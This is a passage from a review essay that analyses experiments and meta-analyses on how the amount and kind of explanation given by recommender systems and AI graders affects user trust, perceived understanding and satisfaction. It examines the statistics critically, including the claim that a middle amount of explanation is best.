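The first three columns of numbers are average ratings. The last two compare each kind of explanation with no explanation, after adjusting for differences such as age and how often people watch films. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

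The generic explanations didn't improve any of the four outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for their effect on cognitive needs runs from about −0.19 to 0.21, so any benefit there was probably no more than a fifth of a point. The contextualized explanations were about as long but raised the cognitive score by 0.42, so the content of an explanation mattered more than its presence in this experiment.

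The paper's two analyses lead to different conclusions about the other outcomes. In simple comparisons of the 2,740 ratings, contextualized explanations did significantly better than no explanation on all four outcomes, and generic explanations significantly reduced people's willingness to watch the film. But each participant could rate up to ten films, and one person's ratings tend to be similar, so treating them as independent makes chance differences look more significant than they are. In the adjusted analysis, which accounts for this similarity, only the two effects with asterisks remain significant.

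The published paper nevertheless concludes that contextualized explanations meet affective needs. In an earlier preprint version with the same title, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) reported "limited benefits" for affective and utilitarian needs, which fits the adjusted results better.

Generic explanations may still have made some people less willing to watch. The adjusted effect has a confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.02, so a real decrease is more likely than not. The explanations' tone could be one reason. The generic explanation of *Interstellar* calls it "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the contextualized one is more serious. The researchers meant to change only the link to the participant's history, but their published examples also differ in style.

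The 0.42 is the effect on the cognitive score, which combines trust with transparency and scrutability. The baseline is also hard to interpret. Most of the questions were about "the text", for example whether it "helps me to trust the recommendation", so people in the no-explanation group were presumably rating the film's details or plot summary. They still gave an average of 4.94 out of 7 for cognitive needs, which suggests that many people will say a text helps them understand a recommendation even when it doesn't explain why the film was recommended.

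### Who was left out, and what people said

Feng and colleagues excluded 642 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey (46%) for failing an attention check, admitting to answering at random, or rating the recommendations too quickly. The researchers had registered these rules in advance, so they couldn't choose rules that favored the result they wanted.

The exclusions could still have left some groups with more people who like explanations, because participants saw the recommendations before the second attention check and the question about honesty. The three groups had nearly equal numbers of ratings (918, 911 and 911), which suggests that the exclusions weren't very uneven. Seeing the same result with everyone included would be more reassuring.

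The researchers also interviewed 30 participants. One said that she trusted an explanation because it mentioned other films and how they were similar. Another said that the explanations had shown him the films weren't for him. The explanations he saw were effective but not persuasive, and they would count as failures in a study that measured only willingness to watch.

Some participants thought there was too much detail. A 37-year-old man said, "Sometimes too much is overwhelming", and another participant felt that a well-written explanation gave away more than he would normally like. Feng and colleagues report that some participants found explanations redundant, and recommend keeping them concise. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The one quoted interviewee who uses the word "redundant" goes on to praise the explanation for helping her picture the action, and she may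 have used the word to apologize for repeating herself. Because the two kinds of explanation were about equally long, the experiment can't show whether shorter ones would have worked better.

The study by Feng and colleagues also can't show how many familiar films an explanation should mention. Ratings rose slightly with the number of films in a participant's history, which they interpret as a benefit of giving more context. But their analysis estimates one effect for all three groups, including the people who saw no explanation. The number of films also wasn't random, because it was higher for participants who had already seen the system's first suggestions. People who had seen more of these films may have given higher ratings because they like this kind of film more.

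The system that generated the contextualized explanations knew which films people had watched but not whether they had enjoyed them. Feng and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat viewing history as a sign of preference, so an explanation can be based on tastes that people don't have. Participants rated the explanations immediately, before they had seen many of these mistakes. Someone who keeps reading that she will love a film because it resembles one she hated may lose the trust she gained from the first explanation.

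A smaller experiment with 140 people and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave broadly similar results, though some were not significant. Both models are now old, and a newer one might write better generic explanations, but it still couldn't explain how a film relates to a person's viewing history without using that history.

### Combining the evidence

Individual experiments differ in many ways, so an average across them is useful. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies of AI systems in general, not just recommenders. They searched three databases for work from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and kept the studies that reported suitable statistics. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22).

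Atf and Lewis describe this correlation as "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak by the scale they use, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

A correlation of 0.20 can still matter to a designer. In an experiment where half the people saw an explanation and half didn't, it would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups, or about a third of a point on a five-point scale if answers were spread as they were in the RIMA study. Detecting that difference would take about 100 people per group, five times as many as Cramer and colleagues probably had.

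The results also vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Designers can expect some benefit on average, but they can't assume that a particular explanation on a particular site will help.

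It is also unclear how much of the 0.20 is causal. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as the cause and trust as the effect, but a correlation from a survey has the same problems as the results from Amazon and Lazada. They also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which don't usually produce correlations, so it is harder to know what the average represents.

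Separating experiments from surveys gives a less uniform picture. Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, used language models to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers on how people interact with AI. The most common finding about an effect was one that linked transparency to trust, with 121 claims from 116 papers. The researchers classified most of these by the type of study:

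| Type of study | Trust increased | No effect | Trust decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation (103 claims) | 94 | 2 | 7 |
| Controlled experiment (14 claims) | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Transparency was associated with higher trust in 91% of the observational claims but only 57% of the experimental ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that these figures are shares of claims, not estimates of an effect. A study of 30 people counts as much as one of 3,000, and one paper can contribute several claims. There were also only fourteen experimental claims, and some of the experiments that found no effect may have had too few participants to detect one.

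Even so, it makes sense that surveys give more positive results than experiments. Someone who likes a system may rate it as both transparent and trustworthy, while participants in an experiment may ignore the added information or not understand it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and colleagues tested four versions of transparency for suggestions given to people exploring data. Transparency didn't significantly change trust in either the easy or the hard task. People used more of the suggestions in the hard task, even though those suggestions were less accurate.

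Explanations can reduce trust, although none of the 14 experimental claims reported a fall. Feng and colleagues describe a study by Sun and colleagues (2023) in which 341 people used a system that recommended fitness plans. People trusted the recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the system had used their friends' social media activity. They were worried about privacy, and they might never have known that the system used this data without the explanation.

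## Where does the claim that a middle amount is best come from?

Designers often hear that trust is highest with a middle amount of explanation. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on essay grades, not recommendations. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, gave 103 people on an online course one of three explanations of a grade. Among those who had expected a better grade, trust was highest with the middle amount of explanation. The evidence for this peak is weaker than the popular claim suggests.

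### From a classroom dispute to an experiment

The idea came from a university class where several teaching assistants shared the grading and some were harsher than others. Students with harsh graders were upset. The instructor comforted them by saying that a statistical adjustment would make the grades fair, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

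Kizilcec tested a similar sequence on Coursera, an online course platform. Each learner wrote an essay, graded it, and received grades from several classmates. Course certificates depended on these grades.

The course combined classmates' grades using an algorithm that corrects for how harsh and how reliable each grader is. Suppose three classmates give an essay 15, 14 and 7, and the third usually grades about 3 points too low. Correcting for harshness alone would raise the 7 to 10 and the essay's average from 12 to 13. Kizilcec cites earlier work in which such corrections made peer grades 30% more accurate. Most learners mistakenly thought their grade was a plain average.

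Kizilcec expected the explanation to matter mainly to disappointed learners, because people look for a reason when a result is worse than they expected (an "expectation violation"). He predicted that describing a fair procedure would restore these learners' trust, and that information about the individual grades would undermine it again.

| Level | Learners | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | "Your computed grade is X, which is the grade you received from your peers." |
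| Medium | 34 | Three sentences saying that the grade was "adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading", naming the statistical method, and adding that this corrects for easy and harsh graders |
| High | 30 | The medium text, plus each classmate's original grade and how the algorithm adjusted it |

The medium text was only 57 words long, but it was technical. It told learners that the course used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Few learners can have known that such an algorithm starts from an assumption about how grades are spread across the class, then alternates between estimating the graders' habits and estimating the essays' merit until both estimates settle.

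On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the way their grade was computed, how fair and how accurate the grading was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust index from 0 to 6. Learners counted as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points higher than the grade they received.

### What the averages show

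| Average trust (0 to 6) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed learners | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Other learners | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Gap | 1.16 | −0.02 | 1.12 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than the others did at the low and high levels, but about as much at the medium level. The gap differed significantly between levels (p = 0.035). The pattern also held when Kizilcec replaced the two-point cut-off with the exact difference between the two grades. Larger disappointments went with lower trust at the low level (a correlation of −0.59) and the high level (−0.55), but not at the medium level.

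The gap in trust between disappointed learners and everyone else was 1.18 points smaller at the medium level of explanation than at the low level, but only 0.70 points of that came from higher trust among disappointed learners. The other 0.48 came from lower trust among everyone else.

The 0.48 difference could be due to chance, and Kizilcec concludes that the explanations didn't affect learners who got the grade they expected. It could also be real, because the medium text told people who were happy with their grade that their classmates were biased, and one of the four questions asked whether they trusted those classmates. If both differences were real, moving from the low to the medium explanation would raise average trust only where more than about 41% of users were disappointed (0.48 / 1.18). About half were disappointed in this course, but a recommender that disappointed half its users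 would need to improve its recommendations first.

Across all learners, the level of explanation made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42). The published figures imply overall trust averages of about 3.6, 3.7 and 3.4. The experiment therefore offers little guidance to a designer who has to show everyone the same level of explanation.

### Testing the peak

With three levels of explanation, the two-lines test amounts to comparing medium with low and medium with high, here among disappointed learners. Kizilcec reports neither comparison. The paper compares disappointed learners with other learners within each level, which tests for a gap between the two groups but not for a peak at the medium level.

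The published figures allow a rough check. The paper doesn't give the number of disappointed learners at each level, but its averages, standard deviations and test results imply about 21 at the low level and 14 at the high level. The number at the medium level can't be determined from them, so this check assumes it was half of the 34. A test that allows for different spreads in the groups then gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the rise from low to medium and about 0.03 for the fall from medium to high. Pooling the spread across all six groups gives about 0.04 and 0.01. The evidence looks stronger for the fall than for the rise, and whether there is a significant peak depends on which test is used. The first test seems safer here, because disappointed learners' answers varied more than other learners' at the low and high levels.

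Kizilcec's study had about 50 disappointed learners. By the sample-size formula from earlier, a replication would need about 190, or about 63 per level, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 0.70.

The trust index is another problem, because one of its four questions is about understanding, which is perceived transparency rather than trust. If an explanation raised understanding by one point and changed nothing else, the index would rise by 0.25. Understanding would have to rise by 2.8 points to produce the whole 0.70 increase alone, which isn't plausible, but it could account for part of the increase. It probably also accounts for part of the fall between the medium and high levels, since Kizilcec mentions that learners reported better understanding at the medium level.

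The three explanations differ in more than length. The low text describes the computed grade as "the grade you received from your peers", although the algorithm had adjusted it, so the medium text is more accurate. The medium text also presents the adjustment as a way to make grades fair, which Kizilcec suggests may be necessary for a good response. An equally long text without this reassurance might not have helped.

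The high level also adds a different kind of information. Suppose the student whose essay got grades of 15, 14 and 7 had expected a 17. She learns from the medium explanation that the course corrects for harsh graders. With the high explanation, she also sees that someone gave her a 7. If she then trusts the grading less, the reason may well be the 7 rather than the amount of text. Two more paragraphs about the algorithm might have had a completely different effect.

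Kizilcec predicted that the effect on trust would depend on the kind of information, with information about the procedure raising trust and additional information about outcomes eroding it. In the paper's abstract, he instead makes a claim about amount, recommending "not too little and not too much". The claim about amount is much easier to remember, but the experiment can't separate the effect of amount from the effect of kind.

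### The author's caveats and how others retell the result

Kizilcec lists the small sample, the reliance on self-reports and the lack of interviews as limitations, and calls for replications in other settings that also follow people's behavior over time. Too few learners got a better grade than they expected for the study to cover that case. Kizilcec describes the evidence for a bell-shaped relation between transparency and trust as "initial", but the support for the three hypotheses as "strong". The second description seems too generous for an interaction with a p-value of 0.035 in a sample of this size.

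Kizilcec suggests that systems adapt to the user by giving procedural information to people whose expectations the system has violated and offering everyone else an option to find out more. The results don't support giving all users a medium explanation, and the paper doesn't recommend it for most systems.

Other researchers omit much of this when they summarize the experiment. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), for example, reports that a medium level of transparency tended to increase trust, that specific details of the calculation decreased it, and that the decrease was correlated with a violation of expectations. It does not mention that the increase, like the decrease, appeared only among disappointed learners. Without that detail, a reader would probably conclude that the medium explanation helped people in general and that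 disappointment made the long one worse.

### Later tests of disappointment and explanation

The least controversial part of Kizilcec's result is that disappointment lowers trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people evaluate six job applicants with advice from an AI system. For three applicants, the system's suitability scores were 40% too low. People trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and the violation of their expectations statistically accounted for the whole drop. The researchers count Kizilcec's study among the few earlier ones relevant to the link between violated expectations and trust.

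Evidence that explanations restore lost trust is more mixed. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) ran one of the closest later tests in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, using software that graded students' writing. They compared no explanation with two kinds: a full-text description of how the system worked in general, and a statement of its accuracy. Neither affected trust, but the difference between the grade students expected and the one they got had a large effect on it. The general description resembles Kizilcec's medium level, so its lack of overall benefit is consistent with the 2016 data, which showed no main effect. However, it does not support the idea that describing the procedure builds trust.

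Other grading studies are more positive, but they compare an explanation with none, so they can't show whether a middle amount is best. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* reports that trust in AI essay scores rose when students learned about the mechanism behind SHAP, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a result. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 155 programming students to receive an AI grader's feedback with or without information about the grader. The informed group read how researchers had developed the grader, took a short quiz on the text, and saw the grader's past accuracy beside each exercise. They rated it more accurate than the other group did (0.90 against 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but were no more willing to let it grade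 them on a test. They had just read that it was about as accurate as a human grader, so some may have repeated this in their ratings.

Two experiments do combine explanations with disappointment, and both found a different effect of detail than Kizilcec did. In *What Are You Hiding?*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) asked 41 people to write about an emotional experience while a meter showed how positive or negative an algorithm rated the text. Some also saw each word highlighted in a color showing how it had moved the meter. Like the classmates' grades at Kizilcec's high level, the highlighting gave information about the individual result.

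The highlighting helped when the meter's score differed from people's own view of their writing. Without highlighting, ratings of the meter's accuracy fell steeply as that difference grew (a correlation of −0.90). With it, the correlation was a non-significant −0.18. But people who agreed with the meter rated it as less accurate when they saw the highlighting, by about 1.4 or 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. The exact figure is uncertain because two coefficients in the published table seem to be swapped. One person wrote, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green."

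Springer and Whittaker measured perceived accuracy rather than trust in this analysis, and their sample was even smaller than Kizilcec's. The experiment compared only two versions, so it can't test for a middle peak either. But it raises a problem for the idea that individual details put disappointed users off. The follow-up paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), added two studies and again found that the benefit depended on the mismatch between what people expected and what the system produced.

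The other experiment is closer to recommendation. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, built a fake dating site and randomly assigned 227 single people to one of nine groups. Users were told the site normally generated five "Top Picks", and then saw two, five or ten. They got no explanation, a concise one or a detailed one.

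The detailed explanation increased trust when the dating site produced too few matches, but the concise one, which was the middle option, worked better when users got the five they expected. This is nearly the reverse of Kizilcec's pattern, where the most detailed explanation did worst among disappointed people.

According to the published abstract, detailed explanations increased trust among users who got ten matches. But Penn State's *To explain or not?*, a university news article about the study, says that a simple explanation was enough for these users. The nine groups had only about 25 people each, so this result is worth replicating before anyone builds on it.

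The dating site and online course results may be compatible if disappointed people want to know more about the procedure but don't want to see an unflattering verdict again. The word highlighting doesn't fit this neatly, because it showed people exactly how the algorithm had misread them and still made them judge it less harshly. Perhaps seeing a machine make an obvious mistake about the word "family" is less painful than seeing a 7 from a classmate. None of these experiments varied the kind and the amount of information separately, so this is a guess.

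### A music recommender where the middle did badly

In a 2013 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. They too had expected the medium version to be a "sweet spot" and the fullest version to overload people.

Each of the 17 participants named five artists. The recommender searched the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for people with similar tastes and picked other artists those people played. It then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees, based on features such as tempo, energy and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight songs and received the explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

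| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it covered | Understanding | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Examples of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a flowchart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores | Highest overall |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One simplified tree | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores | Lower than for the fullest version |
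| High soundness, low completeness | Examples of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest scores | Higher than for the one-feature version |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with a single feature | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, the flowchart | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |

All four groups also received a list of the song features the system could use. The understanding score was the number of correct statements about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4.

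Completeness seems to have helped because the flowchart showed how the parts of the system fitted together, which people couldn't work out from the details of individual songs. Few participants consulted the flowchart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation. Showing people how certain the system was made no visible difference, and only two mentioned it.

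Participants who saw more complete explanations also made fewer wrong guesses about what the system used. Every participant at some point thought it used information that it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Those with the two most complete versions mentioned an average of 4.6 features that the system didn't use, compared with 6.3 for the others. When asked whether the explanations included every important detail, participants averaged 13 out of 21, but those with the fullest version averaged 18.

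Truthful detail without this overview worked less well. People with the two soundest versions spent a lot of time on the decision trees and expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as people with the other versions (7.0 times compared with 3.3). But people also noticed when an explanation was too simple to be true. A participant whose version kept attributing the songs to loudness said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that."

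The results for the one-feature version show that understanding and trust are different. Participants who saw it understood the recommender better than most and thought the explanations were well worth the effort, but they trusted the explanations least. They had good reason to doubt the one-feature rule, which was a crude substitute for the real algorithm, but they also mistakenly doubted that the explanations were complete.

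Kulesza and colleagues' results are weak evidence against a general rule that a middle amount is best. Each version had only four or five participants, and the researchers treated the study as qualitative and didn't test the differences for significance. Their trust score was the sum of two answers, one about whether the explanations were accurate and one about whether they were complete, so it measured trust in the explanations rather than in the recommender. Participants also had a researcher beside them asking questions after every song, and most people choosing music at home would not study a flowchart.

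The medium version was also long. It gave people a decision tree, a list of features and the tastes of ten strangers, much more than the 57 words at Kizilcec's medium level. If trust peaks at a few sentences, all four of Kulesza's versions could be past the peak. "Medium" is relative to the other versions in the same experiment, so advice to choose a medium amount doesn't tell a designer how much to write.

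### The inverted-U hypothesis

Zhao, Benbasat and Cavusoglu (2019), in *Do Users Always Want to Know More?*, proposed that trust in the advice systems of online shops may follow an inverted U, rising to a peak and then falling as the amount of explanation increases. Their argument is more general than Kizilcec's because it doesn't depend on disappointment.

The argument for a middle amount starts from the difference between objective and perceived transparency. More information improves users' perceived understanding, and with it their trust, as long as they have enough time and ability to process it. Past that point, extra detail may make them feel that they understand less, and their trust may fall too.

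For example, if Dana, the user of the invented film service, has 20 seconds, she can take in the comparison between her profile and *The Salt Harbour* and feel that she knows why the film is there. The full calculation would take her two minutes, so she gives up at the formula and decides that she doesn't understand the service after all. A statistician might get through the formula easily in the same 20 seconds, so the statistician's peak would come at a longer explanation, perhaps longer than any the service shows.

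The hypothesis therefore predicts a peak that differs from user to user and can occur in satisfied users as well as disappointed ones. Kizilcec's data offer little support for this, since trust was lowest at the medium level among learners who got the grade they expected. The data also can't show whether understanding affects trust, because the index combines the two. Kulesza's one-feature version fits the hypothesis poorly too, since good understanding went with low trust, though the researchers measured actual rather than perceived understanding.

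The idea was recent for Zhao and colleagues. In an extended abstract from the year before, *Enhancing Users' Trust in Second-Generation Advice-Giving Systems* (2018), they discussed recommenders that infer people's tastes from their behavior instead of asking. They advised designers to say which data a system uses, explain its techniques in plain words, and avoid empty phrases such as "Here are recommendations for you". They didn't yet warn that an explanation could be too detailed.

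The 2019 paper describes research in progress and contains no data. The planned laboratory experiment would vary the level of detail and measure both perceived understanding and trust, which is the right design for this question. No results from it seem to have appeared since, so the paper is a source for the hypothesis but not evidence that the curve exists.

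## What happened when recommender studies varied the amount of detail?

Other researchers have since varied how much recommenders explain. In most of their studies, more detail either raised trust or made no clear difference. None of the studies found good evidence that trust peaks at a middle amount of detail. They conflict on whether fuller explanations make the recommendations themselves seem better.

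### Three levels of detail for recommended tweets

In the RIMA study, Guesmi and colleagues tested three levels of explanation for recommended tweets and three for the interest profile the recommendations were based on. All 31 participants had published at least one scientific paper. The basic explanation of the profile gave the source of each interest. The intermediate one highlighted where the interest appeared in the participant's papers or tweets, and the advanced one used an example to show how the algorithm identifies interests.

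| Average rating (1 to 5) | Tweets: basic | Tweets: intermediate | Tweets: advanced | Profile: basic | Profile: intermediate | Profile: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Perceived transparency | 3.74 | 4.16 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.74 | 4.10 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| Perceived efficiency | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 3.32 | 3.10 |

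Perceived efficiency fell as the explanations grew more detailed. Averaged over tweets and profiles, it dropped from 3.73 at the basic level to 3.58 at the intermediate level and 3.11 at the advanced level. Of the 21 effects that Guesmi and colleagues tested, only this one would still be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. It is also the least surprising, because participants were rating whether an explanation helped them judge the recommendations faster.

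Trust was highest at the middle level of detail for tweets but lowest at that level for profiles, and this difference in pattern was significant (p = 0.035). The apparent peak for tweets depends on a fall of only 0.06 from the middle level to the highest. Averaged over tweets and profiles, trust rose slightly with each level (3.48, 3.58 and 3.67), but this could easily be chance (p = 0.195).

Guesmi and colleagues think the intermediate explanation of the tweets did well because it showed how a participant's interests matched each tweet. Some participants said it helped them find the errors that led to unwanted tweets, yet it got the highest trust ratings of all six explanations.

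Perceived effectiveness fell more steeply, by 0.74 between the intermediate and advanced explanations. This measure is how far people thought an explanation helped them judge whether the tweets matched their interests. A rough check from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the fall is statistically significant (p of about 0.005, even if people's ratings of the two explanations were uncorrelated). The earlier rise of 0.23 to the intermediate explanation isn't significant, even with the correlation of 0.6 assumed in the sample-size calculations, so the data don't establish a peak there. The amount of detail may not have caused the fall, since the advanced explanation also had tiny text and a generic example.

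The recommendations were also poor. Fourteen of the 31 participants complained about their quality, and when asked whether the system knew their interests very well, participants averaged 2.81 out of 5. People who learn more about a system that recommends things they don't like have good reason not to trust it more. The same explanations might help more in a recommender that works well.

Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly with the amount of detail, perhaps because participants wanted different amounts. Chatti and colleagues later examined how personal characteristics affect these ratings.

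### Longer explanations of health plans and car insurance

Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, ran two larger experiments with websites for invented companies. In both, extra detail increased perceived understanding and perceived assurance, which is the feeling that the system will work as intended and take the customer's interests into account. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected extra detail to overload people who weren't experts in AI.

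In the first, 249 people entered their fitness goals and physical condition, and the website recommended a nutrition and wellness plan. Half saw a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors behind the recommendation. The rest saw a 120-word explanation that also described how the system had calculated the recommendation. The longer text raised perceived understanding by about 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.50) and assurance by about 0.28 (0.04 to 0.52).

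The second experiment had 235 participants and a much bigger contrast between the short and long explanations. The short explanation of a car insurance recommendation used 53 words to list factors, such as local traffic and phone use while driving, in order of importance. The long one used 398 words and also described the calculation and the risk assessment. Some participants saw their explanation automatically, while others had to press a button labeled "Read the explanation".

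| Average perceived understanding | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Explanation behind a button | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The longer text improved perceived understanding when it appeared automatically, but not when it was behind the button. Nizette and colleagues report a benefit of 0.45 standard deviations for automatic explanations, which matches the difference in the top row of the table and isn't an average for all participants. The pattern for assurance was similar but weaker, with a benefit of 0.52 for automatic explanations and a reduction behind the button that wasn't significant.

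Nizette and colleagues had predicted that control over the display would strengthen the effect of detail. They suggest that it instead gave people the extra work of finding and interpreting the information themselves. A simpler possibility is that some people never pressed the button, so they would have had the same experience whether the explanation was 53 or 398 words long.

*Less or More* (2025), which tested a language model's recommendations on very small devices, also found a benefit from always showing explanations. They raised both trust and satisfaction compared with no explanations. An adaptive version that didn't always show them did not raise satisfaction.

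Nizette and colleagues tested trust less directly than understanding. They estimated how strongly understanding and assurance predicted each of the three trusting beliefs, but didn't compare trust between the short and long explanations. For car insurance, when the explanation appears automatically, the route from detail through assurance to perceived competence has a strength of about 0.30 (0.52 × 0.58), compared with about 0.14 (0.52 × 0.26) for the route to perceived integrity. Random assignment again supports only the first link in each route, from detail to assurance.

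The websites' analysis of people's data was fake, with a wait of a few seconds added to make it seem real. So the longer explanations made people feel that they better understood a calculation that never took place. This doesn't affect the results on perceived understanding, but it means that the extra assurance wasn't evidence of a better system.

### Why two lengths can't reveal a peak

The insurance experiment doesn't show that 398 words is the best length, or even that trust was still rising at that point. If average trust were 3.4 at 53 words, 4.0 at 200 and 3.7 at 398, an experiment with only the shortest and longest texts would show an increase of 0.3 but miss the peak at 200. An insurer that followed the result would choose an explanation about twice as long as the best one.

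Nizette and colleagues' two experiments together cover explanations of about 55, 120 and 400 words, but their results are hard to combine because the products and participants were different. The benefit was larger at 398 words than at 120, which might suggest that people weren't yet overloaded, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the benefits could be equal. A single experiment with all three lengths would be much more informative.

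*Finding Paths for Explainable MOOC Recommendation*, a study of a recommender for online courses, did compare three lengths.

A 2023 study explained each course with a path of two, four or six links that connected it to courses the person had already taken. Eleven participants preferred the medium path, ten the shortest and only two the longest. One participant complained that the longest path gave the most detailed information but wasn't relevant to the user. This is some evidence that people dislike very long explanations, but an 11–10 split can't show that medium is better than short. Participants also stated which path they preferred, not how much they trusted it.

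### Richer explanations of the same kind of recommendation

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 18 types of explanation for a film recommender. The recommender uses a knowledge graph, a network that links users, films, actors, genres and other facts. It recommends a film by finding a path to it through the graph. For example, a path might go from a user to *Interstellar*, which she has watched, then to the drama genre, and then to *Dark Water*.

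The researchers varied four things in the language model's instructions: the information about the user's expertise, whether they included the user's viewing history, whether they described the recommender as well as the path, and whether they required the model to aim for transparency. A baseline version included only the path. Its explanations averaged about 28 words and one sentence, while the longest type averaged about 150 words.

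The 216 participants rated five of the 18 explanation types. Each participant saw eight explanations of a single type and gave six ratings from 1 to 5, including one for the statement "The movie recommendation is of high quality and fits my taste." Fourteen language models rated all 18 types on the same statements. The table shows averages over the six ratings.

| What the writing model received | People | Model judges |
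|---|---|---|
| A lay user and a transparency goal, but no history or path | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| A lay user, a transparency goal and the viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| A lay user and the viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path only (baseline) | 3.12 | 2.61 |

All six human ratings, including perceived recommendation quality, differed significantly between explanation types. The baseline did worst overall. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), as did explanations that were harder to read.

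These results seem to support fuller explanations, but the extra text was often less truthful. Of the five types people rated, only the baseline gave the system's actual reason for choosing the film. The top-rated type came from a model that had no information about the user's tastes, so its explanations contained an invented viewing history or favorite genre. Wardatzky and colleagues warn that plausible explanations like these could spread false information. Participants were judging films recommended to other people, though, and users are more likely to notice false claims about their own tastes.

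The effect on perceived recommendation quality is also less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each type had 20 explanations, but only five were about films shared across all types, so some groups may have seen better films. The tests also seem to treat each participant's ratings as independent of one another.

The model judges provide a cleaner comparison because they rated every type of explanation for the same recommendations. Their ratings of recommendation quality still changed with the explanation, though people may react differently. DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 for its lowest-rated type of explanation to 3.11 for its highest.

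### How far model judges agree with people

The model judge closest to the human ratings, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an agreement score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. If model judges did agree with people, designers could test dozens of explanation lengths without recruiting anyone. But people barely agreed with one another, with scores of 0.04 to 0.11 within each type, so a model can't match all of them.

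In the table, the model judges' rankings agree with people's mainly in placing the baseline last. The models' averages put seven of the ten possible pairs of the five types in the same order as people's did, but four of those seven pairs include the baseline. Among the other four types, the models matched people on three of six pairs, which is no better than chance. People's averages for these types were close together, so some of the mismatches may be noise in the human ratings.

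Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using model judges to choose which explanations to test on people. The results support using these judges to discard clearly bad explanations, but not to choose between two fairly good ones. Larger models agreed more with people, so newer ones may do better.

### More sources of information, but no better films

In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier and colleagues found no effect of explanations on how people rated the recommended films. Their recommender describes each person as a mixture of five invented types of viewer, such as the "Thrill Seeker" and the "Dark Explorer". For someone who is 70% Thrill Seeker and 30% Dark Explorer, a film that those types would rate 5 and 3 gets a predicted rating of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4.

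Each of the 326 participants received three recommendations under one of four conditions. The first group saw no explanation. The second saw an explanation based on types of viewer, which is how the recommender works. The third saw one based on films the participant had liked, which is easier to relate to but isn't how the recommender works. The fourth saw an explanation that combined both.

Film ratings were about the same in all four groups (p = 0.64). Trust didn't differ significantly among the three groups with explanations (p = 0.078). Only these groups answered the trust question, so the study can't show whether explanations increased trust. The combined explanation scored slightly lower on satisfaction than either of the simpler ones, and people found it slightly less helpful for making an informed decision.

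The researchers limited all three kinds of explanation to two sentences, so the combined explanations weren't necessarily longer. Participants complained about confusing links between films rather than length. Fitting more information into the same number of words can make an explanation harder to follow.

The history-based explanations also scored higher on perceived transparency than the ones based on the recommender's real workings. For the latter, the language model had instructions not to mention the weights of the viewer types, and many participants found the text so vague that it could apply to any film. The history-based explanations were therefore more specific, as well as unfaithful to how the recommender worked.

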